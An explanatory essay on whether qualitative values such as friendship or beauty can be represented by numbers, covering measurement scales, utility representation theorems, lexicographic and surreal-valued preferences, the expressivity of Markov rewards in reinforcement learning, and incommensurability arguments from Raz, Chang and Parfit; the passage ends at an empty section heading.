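# Can Qualitative Values Be Represented by Numbers? Value Functions and Proxy Measurement

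## What it means to represent a value by a number

A value function assigns one number to each option in a set, so that one option gets a higher number than another exactly when it is better. An option can be anything that someone might choose or compare, such as a job, a policy or a whole state of the world. Economists and decision theorists usually call this a "utility function", and they use such functions to describe what people want, predict what people will do and recommend policies. But much of what people care about, such as friendship, beauty and justice, has no units, and scholars disagree about whether a number can represent such things and what the number would mean if it did.

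A tenant is choosing between two flats. One gets sun all day, faces a busy road and costs $1,500 a month. The other is dim and quiet and costs $1,400. The tenant rates the sunny flat 7 out of 10 and the quiet flat 6, and rents the sunny one.

A friend might object that the scores mislead, because sunlight and quiet are good in different ways and a 7 next to a 6 hides this. Bruce Edmonds makes a more general form of this objection in *Against the inappropriate use of numerical representation in social simulation*, where he says that numbers cause the most trouble when people use them needlessly for something qualitative and distort it. Another friend might answer that the tenant did choose one flat over the other, and that anything that chooses has a value function, whether or not it is written down. A third might accept the scores but distrust the letting agent's figures for window area and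 traffic noise, since a measured quantity is only an indirect indication of what living there would be like.

All three friends could be right, because they are talking about different things. The value itself is whatever makes a flat good to live in. The ranking of flats by that value is the pattern of which are better than, worse than or equal to which. A number, such as the tenant's 7, marks a flat's place in that ranking. A physical quantity, such as the decibel level at the bedroom window, can be measured whether or not anyone cares about noise.

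People who complain that numbers mislead are mostly objecting to what is lost when a value is turned into a number. Those who reply that every agent has a value function begin at a later step, the ranking of options, and assume that such a ranking exists. Proxy measures would remain a concern even if everyone agreed on a perfect value function, because someone would still have to work out from decibels and window sizes which flat should get the higher number.

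### Rankings and the numbers attached to them

A ranking is complete when, of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. It is transitive when, for any three options, if the first is at least as good as the second and the second is at least as good as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates these conditions with Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones in higher rows and equally good ones in the same row. Completeness ensures that every option has a place on the page, and transitivity ensures that none appears in two different rows. Jill can then number the rows in any way that gives higher rows higher numbers, and any such numbering is a value function.

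Jill needs only completeness and transitivity to represent the values of finitely many options by numbers. Infinite sets of options and options that involve chance require further conditions, which mathematicians state in representation theorems.

Both conditions, completeness and transitivity, are open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) casts doubt on the requirement that an agent be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Its example against transitivity is a person comparing three cars, for whom speed stands out between the first and second, safety between the second and third, and beauty between the first and third. Some philosophers see no reason why the three judgments should be transitive. Others, including John Broome, hold that transitivity is part of what "better" means.

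Whether a person has a complete ranking also depends on what "preference" means. Some economists identify a person's preferences with what the person chooses or is disposed to choose. Preferences in this sense are automatically complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, provided that the person has to choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better, and a person can lack such a judgement. A tenant with a deadline might toss a coin and sign for the sunny flat without any view on which flat is better, which leaves a gap in the tenant's ranking by value. So people who disagree about whether everyone has a complete ranking may only be using "preference" in different senses.

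"Value function" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. There, the value of a state is the total reward the system is expected to collect from that state onwards, usually with later reward counting for less. This forecast depends on how the system will act, so it can change while the rewards themselves stay the same.

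### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

How much we can learn from a number depends on how freely we could have chosen another in its place. The psychologist S. S. Stevens based his classification of scales on this idea. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation and ended in disagreement, mainly over the word "measurement". In reply, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, counted any assignment of numerals to things by a consistent rule as measurement. He thought it more interesting to ask what kind of measurement it is, and he classified scales by how their numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

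| Scale | Changes of number it allows | What carries information | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Order and the relative size of differences | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Order, differences and ratios | Length, mass |

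Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves the ratios of differences between them but not the ratios of the temperatures themselves. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C, because the same two days are at 68°F and 50°F. But the rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice the rise from 10°C to 15°C on both scales (18 degrees against 9 in Fahrenheit).

For sums to be meaningful, a scale must meet even stricter requirements. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, topaz has 8, gypsum 2 and diamond 10, but there is no sense in which diamond is as hard as topaz and gypsum put together. *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel, 2023) gives this example and another about temperature. If two objects are each at 2°C, adding the numbers gives 4, which is the sum of their distances from the freezing point of water but not the sum of their temperatures. Lengths can be added because laying rods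 end to end is a physical operation that matches addition.

Jill's numbered rows form only an ordinal scale. The ranking of the flats doesn't determine the size of the gap between the tenant's 7 and 6, although the numbers make it look like a known amount. Determining it requires more information about the tenant, which decision theorists usually get from preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities.

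The most common way to misuse ordinal scores, which record only order, is to average them. Suppose two flatmates rate each flat 1 for poor, 2 for fair or 3 for good. One rates the sunny flat poor and the other rates it good, while both rate the quiet flat fair, so both flats average 2. The labels 1, 2 and 10 would keep the ratings in the same order, but the sunny flat would then average 5.5 and win, since the quiet flat would still average 2. With the labels 1, 2 and 2.5, the sunny flat would average 1.75 and lose. The flatmates' opinions are the same in every case. The average of ordinal scores is therefore meaningless as a measure of the flats, because the winner depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

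Rescaling ordinal scores can also change which of two gambles has the higher average score. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble gives even odds of outcomes scored 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes scored 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3.

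Teachers, psychologists and survey companies average ordinal ratings all the time. Stevens thought the practice strictly improper but saw no good purpose in outlawing it, since it often leads to fruitful results. He explained that the average goes wrong to the extent that the steps between ratings are unequal. If the step from poor to fair is about as big as the step from fair to good, the flatmates' tie is about right, but that assumption needs its own justification. The median, the middle item when the ratings are lined up in order, doesn't need this assumption, because it stays in the middle under any relabelling that keeps the order. A 3 looks the same whichever arithmetic operations are valid for it, and Edmonds blames careless averaging on the fact that all of these things are called numbers.

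### Taking the number for the value

Nebel remarks that no one's well-being is a real number, but neither is a rod's length, which numbers can still represent. The same rod is 2 on the metre scale and 200 on the centimetre scale. Numbers can represent length because they can mirror the pattern of comparisons and combinations among rods. Similarly, friendship is not a number, but whether numbers can represent it depends on whether friendships stand in the right pattern. Nebel is unsure about well-being, since each way he finds of making sense of adding one person's well-being to another's brings highly controversial commitments about what is good.

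The number assigned to an option shows how it ranks in a person's preferences, and it is a mistake to treat the number as something the person wants. In the words of *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, "Utility is an indicator of preference. It is not an object of preference." Jill picks a banana over an apple because she prefers the banana. The banana's higher number records that preference but does not explain it.

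Economists have made this mistake, and Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, traces it to their use of "utility" both for a person's good and for the output of a function that represents the person's preferences. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that, if someone's preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average number. John Harsanyi took those numbers to measure how much each outcome matters to the person. Broome objects that this relies on an unstated assumption about risk. If the numbers measure a person's good, then one unit of benefit for certain is as good for her as an even chance of two units or none, but it is quite plausible that the certain benefit is better.

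By 1951, Kenneth Arrow had observed that one could just as well square all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers and describe the same person as maximising the average square root of the new numbers. The preferences would be the same, but the supposed amounts of good would differ. Broome thinks Harsanyi's own work contains a better argument for Harsanyi's conclusion, but that argument does not rest on the word "utility".

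A subtler mistake is to look for the value of an option's parts, when a value function assigns numbers to whole options. Edmonds argues against utilities by pointing out that salt has no usefulness apart from whether it goes on chips or on strawberries. This is true of salt, but the options here are whole dishes, so a value function can rank salted chips high and salted strawberries low without contradiction. Edmonds expects this reply and dismisses it as a fudge, arguing that a separate utility for every combination makes the model useless. That may well be a fair complaint about usefulness, but it does not show that the ranking of dishes cannot be represented by numbers.

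### "True" and "fake" numbers

*True numbers and fake numbers*, a LessWrong post by the user cousin_it, opens with Lord Kelvin's remark that knowledge one cannot express in numbers is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". But cousin_it warns that people who take this seriously may invent a quantity and prove things about it without ever measuring it. He gives mass as an example of a true number and utility as an example of a fake one. Price is also true, but consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the price, is fake even though it too is in dollars. His test is whether different methods of measurement give the same answer and, when they do not, whether people look for the error or accept both answers as valid.

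The test picks out numbers that come from a measurement, and utility as people ordinarily talk about it fails. But a number that only marks a place in a ranking is not a measurement, so failing the test does not make it false. One commenter on the post saw a different danger. People often start with a ranking that has gaps, give every option a number consistent with the comparisons they have already made, and then forget about the gaps. Someone with no firm view on whether eating ice cream is better than solving a crossword ends up with a higher number for one of them. This new comparison doesn't contradict any of the earlier ones, so it is easy to miss that it came from assigning the numbers and not from the person's own judgment.

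An accurate number can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. The target is what someone wants to know about or improve, and a proxy is a quantity they measure in its place. For example, a step count can be a proxy for health. A proxy's validity is how well it tracks the target.

Another comment on cousin_it's post gives an example. Alice would pay $100 for a widget. Carol has a machine that makes one for $10, and she sells it to Alice for $40, so Alice is $60 better off and Carol $30. An economist wants to measure this total benefit of $90, but both women have reasons to lie about their figures, so she records the $40 price instead. Then the machine burns down. Alice buys a handmade widget for $100 from Bob, whose labour on it was worth $100, and neither of them gains anything. The economist has recorded both prices accurately, but her figure has risen by 150 per cent while the benefit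 has fallen to zero. Other readers objected that cheap machine-made widgets would probably sell in much larger numbers, which would raise total spending, but their objections concern how often prices and benefits diverge like this.

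## Which rankings a single number can represent

Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options, like Jill's, has a value function, even if what makes the options good, such as the beauty of a song, is not a quantity. With infinitely many options, some complete and transitive rankings have no value function. The conditions are stricter still if the numbers must also rank lotteries by their average value, or whole courses of action by the sum of the rewards at each step.

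### Options that fit on a list

Suppose a listener ranks five songs by beauty: "Ash" first, "Birch" and "Cedar" tied for second, then "Dogwood", then "Elm". If we score each song by the number of songs ranked below it, "Ash" gets 4, "Birch" and "Cedar" get 2 each, "Dogwood" gets 1 and "Elm" gets 0.

Numbering each song by how many others it beats works for any finite list. If one song beats another, transitivity means it also beats every song the other one beats, so its number is at least one higher. Two equally good songs beat exactly the same songs, so they get the same number.

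Counting fails if the ranking runs in a circle, as it might for the person comparing three cars by speed, safety and beauty. Each car then beats one other, so all three get the number 1, as if they were equally good. No other numbers would work either, because the first car's number would have to be higher than the second's, the second's higher than the third's, and the third's higher than the first's.

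Some infinite sets of options can also be put in a list. A poem is a finite string of characters, so in principle someone could list every possible poem by writing out all one-character strings in alphabetical order, then all two-character strings, and so on. The list never ends, but every poem has a place on it. Mathematicians call such a set countable.

A good poem may be better than infinitely many others, so counting no longer works, but we can instead assign numbers one poem at a time, in the order of the list. The first poem gets 0. If a later poem is exactly as good as an earlier one, it gets the same number. A poem that is better than all the earlier ones gets 1 more than the highest number so far, and a poem that is worse than all of them gets 1 less than the lowest. Any other poem gets the number halfway between those of the earlier poems ranked just above and just below it. For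 example, if the second poem is better than the first, it gets 1. A third poem that falls between them gets 1/2, and a fourth between the third and the second gets 3/4.

Suppose all possible poems are listed and numbered one at a time. Each new poem can get a number that fits its rank without changing the earlier numbers, because there is always another number between any two. Every poem gets its number after finitely many steps, so any complete and transitive ranking of all possible poems has a value function, although no one could finish writing it down. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers carry no information, since listing the poems in a different order would change the gaps.

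### Continuous quantities and Debreu's theorem

The possible values of a continuous quantity, such as length or duration, cannot all be put on a list, even an infinite one. Georg Cantor proved this for the numbers between 0 and 1. Given any list of these numbers written as decimals, we can construct a new one. Its first decimal digit is 4 if the first number on the list has a 5 in that place, and 5 otherwise. Its second decimal digit depends in the same way on the second decimal digit of the second number, and so on. The new number differs from every number on the list in at least one place, so it is not on the list.

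The halfway method cannot reach all the options in such a set. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that a ranking of bundles of continuous quantities still has a value function if it is complete, transitive and continuous. A ranking is continuous if, whenever one option is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change to either option.

The numbers are simple to find when more of each quantity is always better. Suppose the tenant ranks flats by their daily hours of sunlight and quiet. The tenant can compare each real flat with imaginary flats that have equal hours of both, rising smoothly from zero to 24. The first imaginary flat is no better than the real one, and the last is no worse. Continuity rules out a jump from worse to better, so some imaginary flat is exactly as good as the real one. If a real flat with nine hours of sunlight and four of quiet is as good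 as an imaginary one with five hours of each, the real flat gets the number 5.

Continuity is sufficient for a value function but not necessary. For example, suppose a student cares about her exam mark only because she wants to pass, and she values a pass as much as ten free evenings. Her ranking jumps at the pass mark, so it is not continuous, but the number of her free evenings, plus 10 if she passes, still represents it.

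### A ranking that no real-valued function represents

A lexicographic ranking orders options by one good and uses a second good only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters are the same. For example, a patient might rank treatments by how many months she would live, and compare pain-free hours per week only between treatments that give her the same lifespan. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but if lifespans can take any value on a continuous scale, no real-valued function can represent it.

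To see why, suppose such a function existed, and let u(x, y) be the number it assigns to x months of life with y pain-free hours per week. For any lifespan x, the patient prefers one pain-free hour to none, so u(x, 1) is higher than u(x, 0). The numbers between these two form an interval for lifespan x.

Now take a longer lifespan, z. The patient prefers z months with no pain-free hours to x months with one, so u(z, 0) is higher than u(x, 1). The whole interval for z therefore lies above the whole interval for x. The same is true of any two lifespans, so none of the intervals overlap.

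Every interval contains a rational number, which is a fraction of two whole numbers. The intervals do not overlap, so we can choose a different fraction for each lifespan. Fractions can be put in a list, for example in order of the size of their whole numbers, so the lifespans could be listed too. But Cantor proved that the lifespans cannot be listed, so the function cannot exist.

Debreu's theorem does not apply to the ranking because the ranking is not continuous. Living slightly longer than 12 months with no pain-free hours ranks above living exactly 12 months with 100 of them, however small the extra time is. With no extra time, the life with 100 pain-free hours ranks higher.

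If the patient's doctor gives her lifespan x in whole months and her weekly pain-free time y in whole hours, the value function u = 1000x + y represents her ranking. An extra month adds 1000 to u, and no difference in y can make up for it because a week has only 168 hours. Thirteen months with no pain-free hours scores 13,000, while twelve months with all 168 scores 12,168. If y could reach 1000, twelve months with 1000 hours would tie with thirteen months with none, and the formula would fail. The function u = x + y/(1 + y) would still work, because its second term stays below 1 however large y gets.

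The impossibility depends on distinguishing lifespans with unlimited precision. Doctors and instruments report a limited number of digits, so the impossibility is unlikely to matter in practice as long as the outcomes are certain. Multiplying x by 200 or by a million instead of 1000 would give the same ranking, so the 1000 is not a rate of exchange between months and hours.

For continuous quantities, the patient can use values that are not real numbers. One option is the vector (x, y), which she compares by the first entry and, if those tie, by the second. Another is x + εy, where ε is an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. Mathematicians have built number systems that contain infinitesimals and keep the usual rules of arithmetic. In such a system, a single number can represent the patient's ranking.

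### Numbers that also rank lotteries

The functions so far represent only order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used preferences over lotteries to obtain an interval scale, on which the relative sizes of gaps are also meaningful. Two of their theorem's four axioms are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries. The other two, independence and continuity, concern any lotteries A, B and C. Independence means that A is at least as good as B exactly when a nonzero chance of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance of B, and otherwise C. Continuity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some lottery that gives A with a certain probability, and otherwise C, is exactly as good as B.

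*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads, because the coins differ only in what they give on heads.

A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some function gives every outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average of these numbers.

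The outcomes don't have to be quantities. For example, a woman whose closest friend lives abroad might prefer the friend moving back to town (A) to the friend staying abroad while they keep writing to each other (B), and prefer B to losing touch (C). We can give A the number 1 and C the number 0. To find the number for B, we offer her a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with some probability and otherwise C, and vary the probability until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the probability of A is 70 per cent, B must get 0.7, because the lottery's average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

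Any other outcome between A and C gets a number in the same way, and these numbers then determine her choices between more complicated lotteries. For instance, an even chance of B or C averages 0.35. She regards B as interchangeable with a 70 per cent chance of A and otherwise C, so this lottery is as good to her as a 35 per cent chance of A and otherwise C. If a yearly visit without letters gets 0.4, she prefers a guaranteed visit to the lottery.

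The 0.7 measures where B falls between C and A in terms of the risk she would accept. The step from C to B is 7/3 times as large as the step from B to A, and that ratio is the same on any scale that represents her preferences over lotteries. But the 0.7 does not mean that writing letters is 70 per cent as good as having her friend nearby. She could equally give C the number 10 and A the number 20, which would put B at 17, or 85 per cent of A's number.

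The 0.7 also doesn't separate how much she enjoys the letters from how much she dislikes gambling with a friendship. If her brother gives B a 0.7 too, we can't conclude that the friendship matters equally to both of them. Their scales run from 0 to 1 only because someone chose those endpoints, and the gap between A and C might matter far more to one of them than to the other.

### Priorities that no probability outweighs

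The patient's formula, u = 1000x + y, can misrank lotteries. Suppose one treatment gives her 12 months with 100 pain-free hours per week for certain, which scores 12,100. Another gives her 160 pain-free hours but carries a 1 per cent risk of shortening her life to 11 months. Its average score is 12,150, so the formula ranks it higher, but a patient who puts average lifespan strictly first would refuse the risk. A larger multiplier doesn't fix this, because a small enough risk would still leave the second treatment with the higher average score. Her preferences over lotteries violate continuity, and no real-valued function can represent them by its averages.

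In Lehmann's *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, a patient will die within weeks without surgery. With surgery, the patient will either have a long and happy life or die on the operating table. Continuity implies that at some probability of success the patient is indifferent between having the surgery and not having it. Lehmann says that a patient who would choose surgery at any probability above zero is not necessarily irrational, and he represents this preference by giving the long life an infinite value.

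Simply adding ∞ to the real numbers still leaves some rankings that they can't represent. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, compare three coin flips that all yield infinite value on heads. On tails, the first yields nothing, the second yields 10,000 and the third yields −10,000. The second flip is clearly the best and the third the worst, but all three have an average value of ∞, because adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves ∞ unchanged.

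John Conway's surreal numbers avoid this problem. They include the real numbers as well as infinite and infinitesimal ones, and ordinary arithmetic applies to all of them. If heads is worth the infinite surreal number ω, the three averages are ω/2, ω/2 + 5000 and ω/2 − 5000, which rank correctly. Chen and Rubio prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for surreal values. It keeps a form of continuity by allowing surreal probabilities too, so that a person can be indifferent at an infinitesimal chance.

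Vectors are the older alternative. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that dropping continuity from the four axioms leads to vectors compared lexicographically. Hausner's vectors still obey independence, but Lehmann's proposal weakens it by treating two values as equal when the difference between them is infinitesimal relative to their size. In one of Lehmann's examples, two lotteries offer the same chance of a holiday in Hawaii, but one has a free magazine as a consolation prize. Under independence, a person who prefers a magazine to nothing must prefer the lottery with the magazine. Lehmann allows that person to be indifferent between the lotteries.

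### Rewards that add up over time

A goal often concerns a whole course of action. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually express such a goal with a reward function, which determines the system's reward at each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, which states that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step.

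In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver and colleagues proposed that all the abilities associated with intelligence serve to maximise reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022) that a single number is insufficient and that reward should have several components. Neither paper settled which goals a reward function can express, but others have since found fairly exact answers.

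*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. These rewards are standard in reinforcement learning. The paper gives a task with two states and two actions that no Markov reward can express. The system has to choose a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state.

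The same task arises for a cook who serves soup or salad on Monday and again on Tuesday. She wants variety, so soup then salad is as good as salad then soup, and both are better than serving the same dish twice. A Markov reward gives her one number for Monday's dish and another for Tuesday's, without regard to what she served the day before. Call Monday's numbers a for soup and b for salad, and Tuesday's c for soup and d for salad. The four plans then have these totals:

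| Monday | Tuesday | Total reward | The cook's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Salad | a + d | Good |
| Salad | Soup | b + c | Good |
| Soup | Soup | a + c | Bad |
| Salad | Salad | b + d | Bad |

The totals of the two good plans add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals of the two bad plans. If both good plans had higher totals than both bad ones, their sum would be higher too, which is impossible. Counting Tuesday's reward for less than Monday's doesn't change this, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor in every row.

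The cook's ranking is sound, and a value function can represent it by giving 1 to each good plan and 0 to each bad one. But she can't build that function out of separate numbers for each day. If Tuesday's reward could depend on what she served on Monday, she could give herself 1 for a change of dish. The example therefore shows a limit of Markov rewards and gives no reason to doubt that a single number can represent what she wants.

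Whether a reward can express a goal depends on what counts as expressing it. Suppose the cook instead accepts any plan with at least one salad. A reward of 1 for each salad ranks all three acceptable plans above soup twice, since two salads total 2, either plan with one salad totals 1, and soup twice totals 0. But no Markov reward can make the three acceptable plans exactly equal without making soup twice equal to them as well. Abel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their two-state environment.

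Abel and colleagues also found that such tasks are common. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and tested whether any Markov reward would make exactly those policies optimal. Most of their environments had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sets they drew had no such reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more varied. They caution that these trends may not hold in other environments. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a given task and finite environment, or reports that none exists.

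Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the 2021 theorem as the claim that every finite environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. This claim is stronger than what the original paper proves, and it is false for an environment with a single state, where a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for every other action can express every task.

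### The conditions for a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues asked exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, numbers assigned to histories can represent them, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step changes the history's number. These rewards always add up to the right total, but calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened so far.

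A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same experience is added to the beginning of two different histories. The axiom allows this to weaken the preference between them by some factor γ, between 0 and 1, which may depend on the experience. It does not allow the preference to reverse. In symbols, the value of an experience t followed by a history h must be

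u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the experience. For example, if two histories have values of 10 and 4, and an experience with a reward of 3 and a γ of 0.5 comes first, the values become 8 and 5. The gap has shrunk from 6 to 3, but the order is the same. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold if and only if there is a Markov reward of this kind, and they give an efficient way to construct it.

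The cook violates the fifth axiom. After soup on Monday she prefers salad on Tuesday, and after salad on Monday she prefers soup. Multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 can weaken it but can't reverse it, so no single ranking of Tuesday's dishes on their own can produce both preferences. Including Monday's dish in the description of Tuesday's situation fixes the problem. Bowling and colleagues note that a later paper by Abel and others resolved the two-state example in much the same way.

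Having several goals does not by itself violate any of the axioms. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designer's preferences among all combinations of these goods, and among lotteries over the combinations, satisfy the five axioms, one reward function can express those preferences. The preferences can violate the axioms when the designer sets a minimum for the average of one good.

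Suppose a taxi firm wants the most profitable plan whose average safety score is at least zero. Plan A has a profit of 1 and a safety score of 0, while plan B has a profit of 3 and a safety score of −1. Only A is acceptable, so the firm prefers it. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the firm uses its chosen plan or a third plan, C, with a profit of 0 and a safety score of 1. Combining A with C gives an average profit of 0.5 and an average safety score of 0.5, while combining B with C gives 1.5 and 0. Both combinations are acceptable, so the firm now prefers the more profitable one, which includes B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that a single reward can't always express such constraints.

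Abel and colleagues gave a counterexample for each type of task they studied. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) later derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a single reward to represent tasks in three classes, including those with several objectives and those that are sensitive to risk. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extend Hausner's result to decisions over time. They identify a simple condition under which preferences require a reward with two components, the first of which takes strict priority. The best policies for such rewards keep many of the convenient properties of policies for ordinary rewards, unlike the best policies under constraints on averages.

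How independence applies can also depend on where the randomness comes from. Some reinforcement learning methods give a system a bonus for making its own choices less predictable, so it may prefer tossing a coin between two equally rewarding actions to taking either one for certain. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a lottery between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either outcome. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) makes the bonus compatible with the axioms by applying independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the system's own randomisation.

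Markov rewards remain popular partly because they make calculation easy. A system can work out the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of the situation it leads to, without keeping track of the past. Abel and Ho compare eleven ways of specifying goals and list several that can express more than a Markov reward, including lexicographic goals and goals with constraints. They also stress that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function produces, and that different reward functions can produce the same preferences.

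Vectors, infinitesimals and rewards with memory each relax some condition on the numbers, but Hausner, Lehmann, Chen and Rubio, and Bowling and colleagues all assume a complete ranking. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't encode a goal that leaves some outcomes incomparable.

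## Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

A single number per option can represent only a complete ranking. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a choice that seems to make a complete ranking impossible, between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, but they don't seem equally good either. Two options related in this way are incommensurable.

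The Pythagoreans first used the word "incommensurable" for the side and diagonal of a square, because the ratio of their lengths cannot be written in whole numbers. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, points out that real numbers put both lengths on one scale, so they do have a common measure. Chang reserves the word for values that share no unit, though people can often still rank them. Raz's careers are a harder case, because neither seems to be better than, worse than or equal to the other.

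### The small improvement argument

Perhaps the careers are equally good after all, and people are just reluctant to say so. Raz's reply was to make one career slightly better and see what changes. Imagine that the law firm adds a few dollars to the salary. Chang calls the reasoning that follows the small improvement argument, and it has three premises:

1. The law career is neither better nor worse than the music career.
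2. The law career with the raise is better than the law career without it.
3. The law career with the raise is not better than the music career.

If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so law with the raise would be better than music. That contradicts premise 3. The original careers are therefore not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better.

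Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, prove that the argument is valid if "at least as good as" is transitive and "better" means "at least as good, but not the other way round". They reject its conclusion, so they must reject a premise. Hardly anyone disputes that a raise improves a job. Premises 1 and 3 draw their support from the same source, which Elson illustrates with a holiday in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. Katie, who lives in Sweden, can go to Manitoba to see polar bears or to a beach in Florida, which is cheaper but less exciting. She judges neither trip better. She would have judged the same if the Manitoba trip had cost five kronor more from the start, and it would be odd if so small a sum made the difference.

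The three premises together rule out a value function. Suppose u gives each career a number. Neither u(law) nor u(music) can be higher, because neither career is better, so the two numbers are equal. The raise makes u(law with raise) higher than u(law), and therefore higher than u(music). Law with the raise must then be better than music, which contradicts premise 3.

Using infinite and infinitesimal numbers leads to the same contradiction, because any two surreal numbers are either equal or one is greater than the other. Comparing vectors lexicographically doesn't avoid it, because that also ranks every pair. This method suited the patient who put lifespan strictly first, but her ranking was complete.

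A big enough raise might well make law the better career, but the argument needs only one improvement that is too small to do so. Raz called the possibility of such a one-sided improvement "the mark of incommensurability", though he thought that some incommensurable options might lack it, as Rabinowicz (2009) notes in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*. Decision theorists had encountered the same pattern in preferences earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, there is a hint of it in Leonard Savage's 1954 work, and Duncan Luce gave a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

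### Incomparability and parity

Raz accepted the premises and concluded that no comparison holds between the careers. He also argued that some goods depend on people refusing to compare them. Someone who offers a man a large sum to leave his wife for a month will probably offend him. Raz explained this by saying that regarding companionship and money as incomparable is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would mean that anyone who took the money was acting against reason.

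Chang replies that incomparability is symmetrical, but the relation between friendship and money doesn't seem to be. People who would never sell a friend would gladly pay to have one, if that were possible. She suspects that they are emphatically ranking friendship above money, at least up to some sum. This is a fair point about friendship and money, but it doesn't apply to Raz's careers, since neither career seems sacred next to the other.

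A more general worry about incomparability is that it seems to leave nothing to justify a choice. Amartya Sen answers that choosing an option is justified if no available option is better, so either career can be chosen. Raz similarly held that good reasons for each career are enough to justify choosing either. This standard can permit a series of choices that leaves someone worse off than at the start, so opponents argue that a rational agent's ranking must be complete.

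Chang thinks Raz's careers are comparable after all, by a fourth relation she calls parity. Two options are on a par when they can be compared but neither is better and they are not equally good. She argues for parity using the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are so different that it would be strange to call them exactly equally creative.

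Chang's chaining argument uses a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is better than this last sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that when two things are as different as a composer and a sculptor, a small difference in one respect cannot make them incomparable if they were comparable before. So Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up the line to Michelangelo. Since Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo, and the two are not equal, a fourth relation must hold between them.

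The argument's weak point is the principle that extends comparability from each sculptor in the line to the next. It resembles the claim that losing one hair can't make anyone bald, which sounds right at every step but leads to the conclusion that a man with five hairs is not bald. If comparability fades gradually along the line, it can end without any single step seeming to end it. Several philosophers have challenged the argument, and someone who shares Raz's view can say it just shows how blurred the boundary of comparability is.

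Derek Parfit had a related idea, which he illustrated with two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The first poet is neither better nor worse than the novelist. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but still not better than the novelist. Parfit called the first poet and the novelist roughly equal, and he thought they would remain only roughly equal even if we knew all the facts. Chang regards parity as a separate relation, not a loose form of equality, although Parfit's accounts of rough equality leave it unclear how much the two ideas differ.

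### Ignorance of the true ranking

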